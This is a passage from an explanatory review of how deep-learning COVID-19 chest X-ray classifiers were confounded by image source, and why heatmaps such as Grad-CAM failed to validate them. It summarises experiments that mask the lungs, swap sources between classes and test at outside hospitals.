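Removing every duplicate would still leave the confounding. For DarkCovidNet, the sources and labels were as follows.

| Source | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's collection | 125 | 0 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 0 | 1,000 |

Testing whether a network detects the disease or the source requires images of infected patients from the NIH or uninfected patients from Cohen's collection. A network that had learned only the source would misclassify all of these. Internal validation cannot include them, because however the researchers split the data, every held-out image shows either an infected patient from Cohen's collection or an uninfected patient from the NIH. Using more folds or adding more images of these two kinds does not help.

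Zech and colleagues could calculate an AUC within each hospital, because both hospitals had some patients with pneumonia and some without. DarkCovidNet's data doesn't allow this, because an AUC needs both positive and negative cases and no single source supplied both. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues concluded that the effect of the disease is difficult to separate from that of the source in datasets like this. Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, warned that published results based on mixtures of older and COVID-19 datasets might be too optimistic.

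Cohen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using only their own collection. They trained simple classifiers to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias, using features from a network trained on seven large X-ray datasets. They tested the classifiers on one continent at a time and ensured that no research group or website supplied both training and test images. The best average AUC was 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. Other researchers were reporting much higher results with the same COVID-19 images, but the comparison is unfair because telling COVID-19 from other pneumonias is harder than telling it from healthy lungs, and Cohen and colleagues had only 27 images of other pneumonias.

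### The Tohoku University experiment

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Tohoku University in Japan later made a more direct comparison in *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning for COVID-19* (2023). They used two datasets, each with equal numbers of positive and negative X-rays. QaTa-COV19, a merged dataset, had 3,761 of each, with the positives from five sources and the negatives from seven other sources. The second dataset had 2,461 of each, all from BIMCV, the medical image bank of Spain's Valencia region.

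The researchers trained an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-16 on each dataset. They also trained networks on altered copies of the images, including a version with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed. They then tested each network trained on unaltered images on the other dataset. The AUCs below are averages from five-fold cross-validation.

| Training images | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| QaTa-COV19 | QaTa-COV19 | 0.998 |
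| QaTa-COV19 without lungs | QaTa-COV19 without lungs | 0.998 |
| BIMCV | BIMCV | 0.734 |
| BIMCV without lungs | BIMCV without lungs | 0.525 |
| QaTa-COV19 | BIMCV | 0.502 |
| BIMCV | QaTa-COV19 | 0.837 |

In QaTa-COV19, the edges of the images were enough to separate the classes almost perfectly, but in BIMCV, a network given images without the lungs did little better than guessing. These results show how much information was available outside the lungs, but a network given the whole image might still have used the lungs instead.

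The network trained on complete QaTa-COV19 images had an AUC of 0.502 on the other dataset, BIMCV, and in one run it classified every BIMCV image as positive. QaTa-COV19 contained positive images from BIMCV but no negative ones, so the network had probably learned to treat anything from BIMCV as COVID-19. A badly chosen cut-off could also make a network classify every image as positive, but it would not lower the AUC to 0.502.

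The 0.837 in the other direction is weaker evidence that balanced sources produce a network that works elsewhere. Both datasets included positive images from BIMCV, so the network may have seen some of the test images during training. That could help explain why it did better on QaTa-COV19 than on held-out images from its own dataset.

BIMCV may also have been confounded. Zhang and colleagues treated it as a single facility, but Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues report that its COVID-19 images came from 11 hospitals, and the proportion of infected patients may have varied between them. The two datasets also differed in size and patients, so the gap between 0.998 and 0.734 does not measure the effect of confounding alone. To isolate that effect, the researchers would have had to keep the same pool of images and change only how the positive cases were divided between sources, as Zech and colleagues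 did with pneumonia.

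## 2020 and 2021: how papers used heatmaps as evidence

Internal validation could not show whether a network had learned to recognize COVID-19 or the source of the images. Few research teams had suitable images from other hospitals to test this, and many teams used heatmaps instead.

A high test score was sometimes itself a reason for doubt. Umair and colleagues adapted four networks, and three of them flagged every one of the 1,085 COVID-19 X-rays in the test set. In the Lombardy study, about 16% of infected patients had a normal first X-ray, so a network that relies on visible signs of disease should miss some cases. The public collections may have contained few infected people with clear lungs, since doctors tend to publish X-rays with visible abnormalities, or the networks may have used a shortcut. The scores fit both explanations, and a heatmap meant to show which areas of the X-ray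 influenced the network's output seemed a natural way to choose between them.

### Why researchers added heatmaps

Heatmaps were in demand, and Grad-CAM was a convenient way to make them because it works on a trained network without retraining. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (da Silva, Arrais and colleagues, 2023) surveys 32 papers from 2020 onwards that tried to explain the output of deep networks. At least four concern COVID-19, including one that applied Grad-CAM to a network for identifying COVID-19 and other lung diseases. Da Silva and colleagues argue that people are less likely to trust a program that detects pneumonia without giving a reason, and that an explanation gives users grounds to accept or reject a recommendation. They also make the stronger claim that interpretability is "necessary to guarantee that these systems are bias-free".

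Wang and colleagues, who built COVID-Net, gave similar reasons. They wrote that a diagnostic tool can affect people's health, so its designers should keep responsibility and transparency in mind. They published their code and described COVID-Net as "by no means a production-ready solution". Okolo and colleagues wanted a larger study, with several kinds of X-ray machine and patients at several stages of the disease, before anyone judged their network suitable for clinics.

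Ozturk and colleagues were less cautious about DarkCovidNet. They planned to test it further before installing it in local hospitals, but also suggested that patients the network cleared could skip PCR tests. An infected person with clear lungs would then go undiagnosed, even if the network read the X-ray correctly.

### What the papers showed

Zhao, Jiang and Qiu (2021), in *Fine-Tuning Convolutional Neural Networks for COVID-19 Detection from Chest X-ray Images*, studied whether pretraining a network on more photographs helps. Their best network, BiT-M, was pretrained on 14.2 million photographs instead of the usual 1.28 million and classified 96.5% of 400 test X-rays correctly. Mousavi Mojab, Shams and colleagues (2021), in *EpistoNet*, built a classifier from two groups of five networks. In each group, another network sets the weight given to each of the five.

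COVID-Net's heatmaps come from a method called GSInquire, and the other five papers used Grad-CAM.

| Paper | Maps shown | How chosen | Maps of errors | Test images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozturk and colleagues | 2 X-rays | Unstated | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Several COVID-19 cases | Unstated | None identified | None |
| Okolo and colleagues | 4 COVID-19 cases | Unstated | None identified | 243 X-rays from Hannover, all COVID-19 |
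| Umair and colleagues | 1 COVID-19 case with 4 networks, plus 1 illustration | Unstated | Possibly one | 450 X-rays from Pakistan, no accuracy given |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 positive and 2 negative cases | At random | None | None |
| Mousavi Mojab and colleagues | Some test images | Unstated | Yes, missed COVID-19 cases | None |

Only Zhao and colleagues chose their examples at random. Even four random maps are weak evidence of how a network usually behaves. If a third of a network's maps were centred outside the lungs, four random maps would still all be centred on the lungs about 20% of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. To be 95% confident that fewer than one map in twenty is misplaced, a researcher would need 59 random maps with none misplaced. Software can draw 59 maps in minutes, but someone then has to judge them or write a program that measures how much of each map lies over the lungs.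 None of the six papers reports such a measurement.

The authors also judged their own maps, except for DarkCovidNet's, which Ozturk and colleagues gave to a radiologist along with the network's worst errors and the correct labels. The radiologist made some useful comments, including that the network did badly on poor-quality X-rays and on patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure in which the whole lung looks pale. In one case, the network had classified a patient labelled "no findings" as having pneumonia, and the radiologist found a mass. In another, it had classified a COVID-19 patient as having pneumonia, which the radiologist considered correct because COVID-19 pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia.

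The radiologist's comments were mostly about the X-rays and their labels. They also noted that the coloured area of the heatmaps was larger in patients with COVID-19 than in people without it. But if the software scaled each map to its own maximum, as is usual, differences in colour between patients are hard to interpret. Ozturk and colleagues wrote that they had shared the output to confirm that the model was robust, and that a radiologist had approved it.

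The radiologist knew the correct answers and had nothing to compare the maps with. A stricter test would have mixed the network's maps with maps from other patients, or from a network with random weights, and asked the radiologist to pick out the real ones. If the radiologist could not do so, approval of the real maps would be very weak evidence.

The tests on outside images were no more decisive. Okolo and colleagues chose X-rays from Hannover Medical School to be sure that none had appeared in the training data. Their network classified 234 of the 243 correctly, or 96.3%. But every image showed COVID-19, so the test could not reveal false alarms. A program that labeled an image COVID-19 whenever it looked unlike the normal and pneumonia X-rays in its training data could have scored just as well.

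Umair and colleagues' 450 X-rays from Pakistan included both infected and normal patients, which made them a better test. They wrote that three of their networks classified the local images accurately and that the fourth, VGG16, misclassified them, but they gave percentages only for the public test set. They printed all four networks' Grad-CAM maps for one local patient but didn't discuss how the maps differed. If VGG16's map looked much like the others, that would have been a reason not to treat a good-looking map as a sign of an accurate network.

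Mousavi Mojab and colleagues avoided the public collections because they could not verify the images. They used 2,500 X-rays from one health system in Michigan, half of them from patients with COVID-19, and radiologists labelled each one. This removes the crudest form of confounding by source, although departments within a health system can also differ, as Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai. No approach from other groups reached 70% accuracy on these images. The authors do not say which approaches they tried or whether they retrained them, so this is only weak evidence that results from the public collections did not generalize.

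### Three uses of a heatmap

A heatmap can help a clinician read one patient's image, help developers find faults in a network, or assure readers that the network is sound. The six papers claim different combinations of these uses.

| Paper | Helping a clinician | Finding faults | Assuring readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozturk and colleagues | A second opinion, and a way to follow treatment | Not claimed for heatmaps | A radiologist approved the output |
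| Wang and colleagues | Better-informed screening | Catching right decisions made for wrong reasons | The network does not use improper information |
| Okolo and colleagues | Not claimed | Not claimed | The network does not use artefacts or the image source |
| Umair and colleagues | Not claimed | Not claimed | "Transparency", with no specific conclusion |
| Zhao and colleagues | Help with screening, and new visual signs | An odd pattern in negative cases | Appropriate trust, with no claim of soundness |
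| Mousavi Mojab and colleagues | Locating signs of COVID-19 | Possible causes of missed cases | The network focuses on lung opacities |

Each use calls for a different kind of evidence. To find out whether heatmaps help clinicians, researchers could ask doctors to read one set of X-rays with heatmaps and another without, then compare their diagnoses. None of the six teams did this. Heatmaps could pass such a test without being faithful, because a map might draw a doctor's attention to a patch of haze even if the network's score came from something else in the image.

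A heatmap used to find faults only has to raise a suspicion that developers can then check. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM this way with their network for telling doctors from nurses. If a map is misleading, the check will usually reveal it, and the developers will have lost only some time.

Mousavi Mojab and colleagues printed heatmaps of COVID-19 cases that their classifier, EpistoNet, had missed, which few authors did. They blamed the errors on textures that were hard to tell apart, or on medical devices and wires in the image. They describe no test of the second explanation, such as digitally removing the wires and checking whether the classifier's scores changed. If wires can cause errors, they can also lead to some of the correct answers, particularly if infected patients are more likely to be attached to monitors.

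Mousavi Mojab and colleagues wrote that in the correctly classified cases "it is obvious" that the model focuses on lung opacities. They treated these heatmaps as evidence about the classifier in general, but treated the heatmaps of misclassified cases as evidence about individual images. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a single network, while EpistoNet combines many networks. The authors do not say which one they used, so it is also unclear what the heatmaps represent.

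### COVID-Net's audit

Wang and colleagues made the most ambitious claim for heatmaps, calling their use an "explainability-driven audit" to check that COVID-Net did not base its decisions on features outside the body, symbols printed on the image or imaging artefacts.

They had designed COVID-Net with two programs, a generator that produces neural networks and an inquisitor that analyzes those networks and proposes changes to the generator. GSInquire uses the inquisitor to explain a decision. It feeds an X-ray into parts of the network, measures their responses, and uses them to calculate a set of changes to the generator's numbers. A further transformation turns these changes into areas on the X-ray, which the authors printed in red and called the critical factors in the decision.

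The process is so indirect that it is hard to tell from the description why the red areas should match what the network used. Adebayo and colleagues had not included GSInquire in their sanity checks, so it lacked even the limited reassurance available for Grad-CAM. The audit was also not independent, because the team that built the network inspected it using part of the system that had designed it.

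Wang and colleagues reported that the critical factors lay mainly in the lungs. They wrote that in correctly detected cases these areas often corresponded to known signs of COVID-19, such as ground-glass opacity and abnormalities on both sides, but they did not say how often. They concluded that they had validated COVID-Net as "not relying on improper information to make decisions".

They printed only X-rays of patients with COVID-19. But a network could have done well on COVIDx by recognising the RSNA images, none of which showed COVID-19. Any sign of this would then be more likely to appear on the maps of uninfected patients, which the audit did not show. Okolo and colleagues also showed only positive cases.

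COVID-Net's errors do not show whether it recognised images by their source. It missed 9% of the COVID-19 cases in its test set but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in only one other patient. VGG-19, one of two standard networks that Wang and colleagues trained on the same data, missed 41% of COVID-19 cases, yet 98.4% of its COVID-19 diagnoses were correct. If the RSNA images were easy to recognise by their source, even a weak network should produce few false alarms. But a network trained on few COVID-19 images may also produce few false alarms because it rarely predicts COVID-19.

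Before training, the team took one direct precaution against shortcuts by cutting off the top 8% of every X-ray, where text often appears. This prevents the network from using text in that strip, whatever a heatmap looks like, but it does not remove markers lower down or differences that run through the whole image.

Wang and colleagues argued that correct decisions made for the wrong reasons are very difficult to detect without an audit like theirs. Badgeley and colleagues had detected this problem without one in 2019, by testing their hip fracture network on closely matched patients. COVIDx was too confounded for that kind of test, but Wang's team could have looked for X-rays from a hospital that treated both infected and uninfected patients.

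### From lung-centred heatmaps to a sound model

Okolo and colleagues stated the reasoning behind assurance most directly. Their four maps showed the network focusing on the lungs, as they had expected. "We can be confident", they wrote, that the network relies on areas with information about COVID-19, viral pneumonia or healthy lungs, and not on artefacts or the source of the images. Written out in full, and extended to a claim that the model is sound, the argument needs five premises:

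1. Each heatmap correctly shows which areas of the X-ray raised the network's score.
2. The heatmaps in the paper are typical of those that the network produces.
3. The bright areas in these heatmaps lie over the lungs.
4. If the network relied on a shortcut, the bright areas would lie somewhere else.
5. A network that relies on signs of disease in the lungs will also work on patients from other hospitals.

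The first four premises lead to the conclusion that the network relies on signs of disease. The fifth is needed to conclude that doctors elsewhere could use the network.

None of the six teams tested whether its heatmaps were faithful (premise 1). They cited the papers that introduced the methods, but Selvaraju and colleagues' own test of Grad-CAM found only a weak correlation. A few hand-picked maps are also poor evidence of what is typical (premise 2).

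The position of the bright areas (premise 3) depends on how the researchers prepared the images. For EpistoNet, they cropped every X-ray to the rib cage with a small margin. The lungs fill much of such an image, so a bright patch in a random place would often overlap them. A match with the actual opacities, which Wang and colleagues and Mousavi Mojab and colleagues both claimed, would be much more informative. To establish a match, radiologists would have to outline the opacities before seeing the maps, and the researchers would have to measure the overlap.

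The argument then depends entirely on whether shortcuts are visible in the heatmaps (premise 4). As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 100 COVID-19 networks are sound and 50 rely on shortcuts. Suppose also that 90% of the sound networks produce lung-centred maps, and that 60% of the shortcut networks do too, because traces of an image's source are spread across the whole image.

| | Lung-centred maps | Maps centred elsewhere |
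|---|---|---|
| Sound networks | 45 | 5 |
| Networks with shortcuts | 30 | 20 |

Of the 75 networks with lung-centred maps, 30 (40%) rely on shortcuts. A reader who initially put the chance of a shortcut at 50% should therefore lower it only to 40% after seeing such a map. Of the 25 networks with maps centred elsewhere, 20 rely on shortcuts, so a misplaced map should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. With these figures, heatmaps would be helpful for finding faults but nearly useless for ruling them out. If only 5% of networks with shortcuts produced lung-centred maps, such maps would be strong evidence against a shortcut, because they would lower the chance of one to about 5%.

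To learn the real figures, researchers would have to train networks known to use shortcuts and look at their heatmaps. None of the six papers describes doing this. The available evidence was discouraging, because Zech and colleagues had found signs of the hospital across most of an average NIH image.

The example also leaves out the possibility that a network uses both shortcuts and signs of disease. DarkCovidNet's errors suggest that it may have used both. A faithful heatmap of such a network could highlight real opacities even if most of the network's high accuracy came from a shortcut.

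Even a network that uses only signs of disease may fail at another hospital (premise 5). For example, if researchers train a network on images of severe COVID-19 and healthy lungs, it may learn that any consolidation means COVID-19. Its heatmaps will correctly highlight the consolidation, but the network will be wrong most of the time in a ward full of patients with bacterial pneumonia.

### When the maps fell outside the lungs

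Only Zhao and colleagues, among the teams in the group, reported specifically on maps of negative cases. BiT-M's maps highlighted an area within the chest in their two positive cases, but in the two negative cases the network seemed to respond more to the edges of the image.

Maps for the answer "negative" may be bright at the edges because healthy lungs contain no lesion to highlight. But borders and text markers also appear at the edges. The test images came from two RSNA collections, a COVID-19 database and the 2018 pneumonia set, and the infected patients could only have come from the COVID-19 database. If most of the uninfected patients came from the pneumonia set, BiT-M could have separated the two groups by their source. It produced no false positives on the 200 negative test images, which is consistent with separation by source but does not prove it.

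Zhao and colleagues wrote that the pattern deserved investigation and said clearly that their system was not ready for clinical use. They could have begun by blanking out the edges and retesting the network. However, they also suggested that finding the cause would help explain new visual signs for radiologists to use. Wang and colleagues likewise hoped that COVID-Net's critical factors might reveal new signs of the disease. Networks may well find such signs, but if researchers treat a heatmap that highlights the lungs as confirmation and one that highlights other areas as a possible discovery, no heatmap can count as evidence against the network.

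Ho, Park and colleagues (2021) did treat misplaced heatmaps as a fault. In *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Severe Progression in COVID-19-Infected Patients*, they used CT scans to predict which infected patients would become severely ill. They studied 297 patients at five hospitals in Daegu, South Korea, of whom 42 later needed intensive treatment or died. One network used only the scans, and another combined them with 19 clinical facts such as age and oxygen level.

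When Ho and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the raw scans, almost all of the highlighting lay outside the lungs, apparently at random, and only a little fell on diseased lung. They noted that images from different scanners differ and suggested that the area around the lungs might be causing wrong predictions. They therefore tried two other versions of the scans. In the first, they removed everything except the lungs and airways. In the second, they also replaced the lung tissue with a few numerical codes for normal lung, ground-glass opacity and denser abnormalities. The AUCs below are averages from five-fold cross-validation.

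| Images | Scan only | Scan and clinical facts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scans | 0.781 | 0.896 |
| Lungs only | 0.804 | 0.928 |
| Coded abnormalities | 0.813 | 0.916 |

Removing the surroundings did not worsen the results and may have improved them, but with only 42 severe cases, differences of this size could be due to chance. A network that used only the clinical facts had an AUC of 0.851, higher than that of any network that used only scans.

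It is also unclear whether the raw-scan network used a shortcut. The patients who became severely ill were on average 14 years older than the rest, and age affects the heart, bones and muscles that a chest CT shows, so the tissue around the lungs may have contained real information about a patient's risk. A heatmap that highlights this tissue is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot show whether the network relied on signs of age or on a difference between scanners.

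After the change, the maps highlighted abnormal areas of the lungs. Ho and colleagues reported a high overlap with the actual lesions and took this as evidence that lesion features help predict severe illness. But they had already removed nearly everything else a map could highlight, and in the coded version they had given abnormal tissue higher numbers than normal tissue. The maps were therefore much weaker evidence than the same maps would have been on raw scans. Removing the surroundings also does not remove any scanner differences that affect the lungs themselves. Ho and colleagues resampled and normalised the scans to reduce such differences, and left testing on patients from other centres to future research.

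## 2020 to 2022: experiments on what the models relied on

Researchers could not tell from heatmaps whether a network had learned to recognize COVID-19 or the source of its images. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tested this by hiding the lungs, hiding everything except the lungs, or using images from new sources. Most of these groups also drew heatmaps, many of which highlighted areas unrelated to COVID-19.

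### Hiding the lungs

A network should not be able to diagnose COVID-19 pneumonia from an X-ray that doesn't show the lungs. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, removing most of the lungs, and trained networks on what remained. They used one collection of COVID-19 images and three older collections of images from patients without the disease, and ran two tests that measure different things.

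In one test, which involved no diagnosis, the network had to identify which collection an X-ray came from using only the outer part of the image. The AUCs ranged from 0.92 to 0.999, so the outer part was often enough to identify the source almost perfectly.

In the other test, the researchers trained the network to distinguish COVID-19 images from the rest, but they left one of the older collections out of training and took the uninfected test images from it. The network therefore could not score well just by learning what the uninfected training images looked like. Its AUC was 0.68, 0.62 or about 0.4, depending on which collection they left out.

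With the lungs blacked out, the images showed almost nothing that could be used to diagnose COVID-19, so a fair test would have given an AUC of about 0.5. The distance from 0.5 shows how much the image sources distorted the result. The AUC of 0.68 is therefore not good evidence that the network could diagnose COVID-19, even weakly. When the AUC was about 0.4, the network usually scored uninfected patients higher than infected ones. Maguolo and Nanni noted that a left-out collection can look very unlike the other uninfected images, so a network may mistake it for COVID-19. They suggested that researchers use their method to check whether a test is fair.

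Most COVID-19 papers tested their networks on held-out images from the training collections, so the networks could have used nearly all of the source information that Maguolo and Nanni detected. Like the Tohoku University experiment, Maguolo and Nanni's does not prove that they did. It also gives only a minimum for the amount of source information, because the black area hid any differences between the collections in the centre of the image.

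Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, ran a more detailed version of the test on COVIDx, the dataset Wang and colleagues built for COVID-Net. They used a program that outlines the lungs to make four altered copies of every X-ray. Two copies kept only the lungs, one cut out along their outline and the other inside rectangular boxes. The other two removed the lungs in the same two ways. The boxes mattered because a lung-shaped hole still shows the size and shape of the lungs, although even a box gives some idea of their size.

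The researchers trained five networks, including two retrained COVID-Net models, separately on each version. Each network classified images as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. The published figures imply 100 test images per class, so guessing would be about 33% accurate.

| Network | Whole image | Only lungs | Only lung boxes | Lungs removed | Lung boxes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net CXR3-A | 91.0% | 89.0% | 91.7% | 90.3% | 84.7% |
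| COVID-Net CXR4-A | 91.3% | 90.3% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| AlexNet | 91.7% | 88.7% | 91.0% | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| VGG-11 | 93.0% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 89.7% |

Removing the lungs along their outline lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points, and removing whole boxes around them lowered it by 3.6 to 10 points. Three of the five networks did slightly better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible, but only by three or four images. With the boxes removed, the two versions of COVID-Net found 88% and 92% of the COVID-19 cases, compared with 87% and 89% when given the whole image.

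Sadre and colleagues trained a new network for each version, so these figures also measure only how well a network can perform on the dataset without the lungs.

Sadre and colleagues also drew Grad-CAM maps for the ResNet-50 networks. The maps typically highlighted the lungs when these were visible, and areas such as the stomach and arms when they were not. They suggested that the highlighted areas may be arbitrary. But a faithful map would also highlight areas outside the lungs when the lungs were not visible, because a network trained without them has to rely on other areas.

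The maps for whole images are a bigger problem for using heatmaps as validation, because they looked reassuring even though a network could reach 89.7% accuracy on the dataset from images that didn't show the lungs. A team that had drawn only these maps would have had no reason to suspect the dataset.

### Showing only the lungs

If all the shortcuts were outside the lungs, blacking out everything but the lungs would remove them. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, using 2,678 X-rays from eight sources. Cohen's collection supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images, and the RSNA supplied 2,000 of the other images.

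They trained three ImageNet networks on whole images and on images that showed only the lungs. In a separate experiment, they trained the same types of network to identify the source of an image. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (sensitivity) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The table gives the best score of the three networks in each case.

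| Task | Whole image | Only lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify COVID-19 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Identify other lung opacity | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Identify normal lungs | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Recognise images from Cohen's collection | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Recognise images from the RSNA | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Hiding the surroundings made COVID-19 harder to identify but hardly affected the other two classes, as would be expected if the networks had been using a shortcut specific to COVID-19. Teixeira and colleagues suspected that the shortcut was the words "AP Portable", which appear on X-rays of patients too ill to stand.

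The source also became harder to recognise, but networks could still pick out RSNA images from the lungs alone. The researchers acknowledged that the networks may have done this partly by telling healthy lungs from diseased ones. Nearly all the normal X-rays came from the RSNA and most COVID-19 images came from Cohen's collection, so a network that recognised healthy lungs could often guess the source.

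Teixeira and colleagues objected to showing only a few heatmaps, since authors may choose examples that support a particular result. They instead made maps for all 519 test images, using both Grad-CAM and LIME, which divides an image into small regions and looks for those that raise the score of the predicted class. For each method, they combined the maps into one picture per class and network. These pictures are much better evidence of a network's usual behaviour than a few examples, although combining maps can blur a shortcut whose position varies between images, such as a cable.

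For networks trained on whole images, the combined maps often highlighted the upper corners, where text tends to appear. In two of the three networks, the maps for normal lungs and other lung opacity hardly covered the lungs. The published maps for COVID-Net and for Okolo and colleagues' network showed only COVID-19 cases, so they could not have shown this pattern.

For networks trained on images of the lungs alone, the maps highlighted the lungs, but the images contained almost nothing else, as with Ho and colleagues' masked CT scans. Teixeira and colleagues took the maps to mean that these networks were more reliable despite their lower scores.

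In another experiment, Teixeira and colleagues trained lung-only networks on COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and tested them on COVID-19 images from two other collections, then did the reverse. The best network had an average F1 score of 0.74, and the best AUC was 0.9. They concluded that the network was identifying COVID-19 rather than the source. However, most of the uninfected cases in both training and testing were RSNA images. A program that labeled every non-RSNA image COVID-19 would have had F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.90 on the two halves of the data, higher than the network's. The researchers warned that the test was not free of bias.

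Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images for the automatic detection*, also compared ways of preparing images, using more than 79,500 X-rays. They reported 91.5% accuracy for the version that isolated the lungs and called it their "worst but most explainable experiment". Isolating the lungs makes a network easier to explain only in that it rules out everything outside them.

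### Testing on new sources

In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) assembled 655 X-rays of COVID-19 from Spain, Germany and the United States, and 1,069 X-rays of other pneumonia from before the pandemic. They avoided X-rays of children and images copied from journal articles, and cropped each image to a box around the lungs, which removed most of the text in the corners. When they trained and tested a ResNet-50 network on a mix of all the sources, it reached an AUC of 0.997. They considered this suspicious because expert radiologists find it hard to diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone.

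The researchers then trained networks on images from one source per class, and tested them on held-out images from those sources and on images from other sources.

| COVID-19 training images | Pneumonia training images | AUC on the same sources | AUC on new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| BIMCV, Spain | PadChest, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score comes from only 30 test images, but the fall to 0.38 is too large to be explained by the small test set. A score well below 0.5 suggests that the network had learned some feature that separated Hannover images from NIH images, and that the new sources happened to show the opposite pattern.

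The two Spanish collections came from the same regional health system, and the same team prepared both. When Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained a network on them, it scored lower on familiar sources and higher on new ones, as expected with fewer shortcuts. They thought the network might have learned some real signs of disease, but that most of its performance still came from confounding. The pneumonia images predated the pandemic, so the classes still differed by date. The researchers also suggested that a hospital might reserve one X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, so a network could learn to recognize the machine instead of the disease.

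They next tried to adapt a network to new sources by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from BIMCV and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, an American collection. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on other BIMCV images and from 12% to 94% on other CheXpert images. The researchers hoped the extra training had helped the network ignore differences between sources. But all the new COVID-19 images came from BIMCV and all the new pneumonia images from CheXpert, so the network may instead have learned to recognise two more sources.

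Ben Ahmed and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find out which explanation was right. They expected a sound network to rely mainly on the lungs and a faulty one to rely on irrelevant areas, but they called the results inconclusive and said they could not tell whether the network still used shortcuts. Two small test sets, one of infected patients from CheXpert's hospital and one of uninfected patients from BIMCV, would have been more useful.

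In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) ran a test of this kind by swapping sources between the classes. They started with two datasets that each contained infected and uninfected patients. The first came entirely from BIMCV and included only X-rays from patients who had an RT-PCR test on the same day. The second was a later version of COVIDx, in which all the uninfected patients came from the RSNA and all the infected ones from elsewhere.

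They then made two more datasets by combining the infected patients from each original dataset with the uninfected patients from the other. A network that had learned to recognize the disease should do about as well after the swap, but one that had learned to recognize the source should get most answers wrong, because each source now had the opposite label.

The table gives the range across four ImageNet networks. Every test set had 300 infected and 300 uninfected patients, so random guessing would give a precision and recall of about 0.5.

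| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV | BIMCV | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
| BIMCV | COVIDx | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| COVIDx | COVIDx | 0.96–0.98 | 0.77–0.87 |
| COVIDx | BIMCV | 0.56–0.61 | 0.44–0.55 |
| BIMCV infected, COVIDx uninfected | Same sources | 0.94–0.98 | 0.98–1.00 |
| BIMCV infected, COVIDx uninfected | Swapped | 0.30–0.44 | 0.42–0.80 |
| COVIDx infected, BIMCV uninfected | Same sources | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–0.94 |
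| COVIDx infected, BIMCV uninfected | Swapped | 0.10–0.32 | 0.04–0.08 |

In the last row, the networks missed at least 92% of the infected patients. These patients came from BIMCV, which had supplied only uninfected patients in training. When BIMCV had instead supplied only infected patients in training, the networks' precision and recall imply that they diagnosed COVID-19 in nearly every uninfected BIMCV patient. Ordinary differences between hospitals could make a network less accurate, but they would not explain why its errors followed the training labels of each source so closely.

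Dhont and colleagues also blacked out everything except the lungs and retrained the networks. Precision was still 0.95 to 0.98 on COVIDx, with recall of 0.80 to 0.87, but precision was only 0.61 to 0.63 when the same networks were tested on BIMCV, so the shortcut must also have been available within the lung area. They attributed it to differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast or noise, rather than to text or symbols, even though they had standardised the brightness of every image. The experiment shows that the networks didn't need text outside the lungs, but it doesn't separate contrast from other differences within the lung area, such as lung size or cables across the chest.

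The networks trained on BIMCV performed about equally well on both datasets, but not well enough for screening. Dhont and colleagues pointed out that BIMCV probably included mildly ill patients with no visible signs of disease. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports better results from a study of 250 people with COVID-19 and 250 without, drawn from two hospitals in Lombardy. The AUC was 0.89 in cross-validation and 0.81 on 110 new patients from one of the hospitals. The classifier's sensitivity on those new patients was 80%. Two radiologists who read X-rays for the study had sensitivities of 63% and 64% at the two hospitals. Networks may therefore be able to learn something useful about COVID-19 from X-rays, but these scores were well below the near-perfect ones that confounded datasets produced.

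### Three published designs at a Leeds hospital

In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) trained each of three published designs (COVID-Net, DarkCovidNet and CoroNet) on COVIDx to distinguish between COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. They then tested the networks on COVIDx, on a mixture of two other public collections, and on 1,369 X-rays from a teaching hospital trust in Leeds.

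| Network | COVIDx | Other public images | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |

COVID-19 accounted for 611 of the Leeds images, so a program that gave every patient that diagnosis would have been right 45% of the time. None of the three networks was clearly more accurate than that.

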